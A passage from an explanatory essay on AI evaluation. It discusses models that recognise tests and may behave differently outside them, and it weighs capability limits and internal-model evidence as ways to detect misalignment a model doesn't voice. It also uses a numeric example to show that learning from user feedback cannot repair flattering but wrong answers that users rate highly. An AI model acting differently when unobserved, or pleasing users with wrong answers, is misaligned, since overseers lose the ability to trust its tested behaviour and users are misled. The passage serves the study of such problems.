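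For now, the best reply to this concern is limited capability, because a model that can't cause a catastrophe won't cause one even if it behaves differently outside tests. This reply weakens as models become more capable, and it depends on tests that measure capability correctly. Evidence from inside the model could stay useful for longer, because two different policies with identical test results must differ somewhere in their computation. Lindsey's team now focuses partly on detecting misalignment that a model doesn't put into words.

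### What learning after release can repair

A model's ability to recognise tests is a greater problem for best policy identification than for minimising cumulative regret, because identification certifies a policy before anyone uses it. When a system learns from real use, its developers don't have to infer its behaviour there from tests. But it can only correct failures that appear in its feedback, and users may rate a subtly wrong answer highly.

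Suppose new tasks initially add 0.1 to the average loss per response, and every update halves that amount. After five updates, about 0.003 remains. If the feedback also misses a loss of 0.02 per response because users like the answers, that loss remains no matter how many updates follow. Continued learning can correct for a change in tasks when the feedback is right and the mistakes are reversible. Correcting the feedback itself requires a different source of information, such as the expert testers whose doubts OpenAI overruled.
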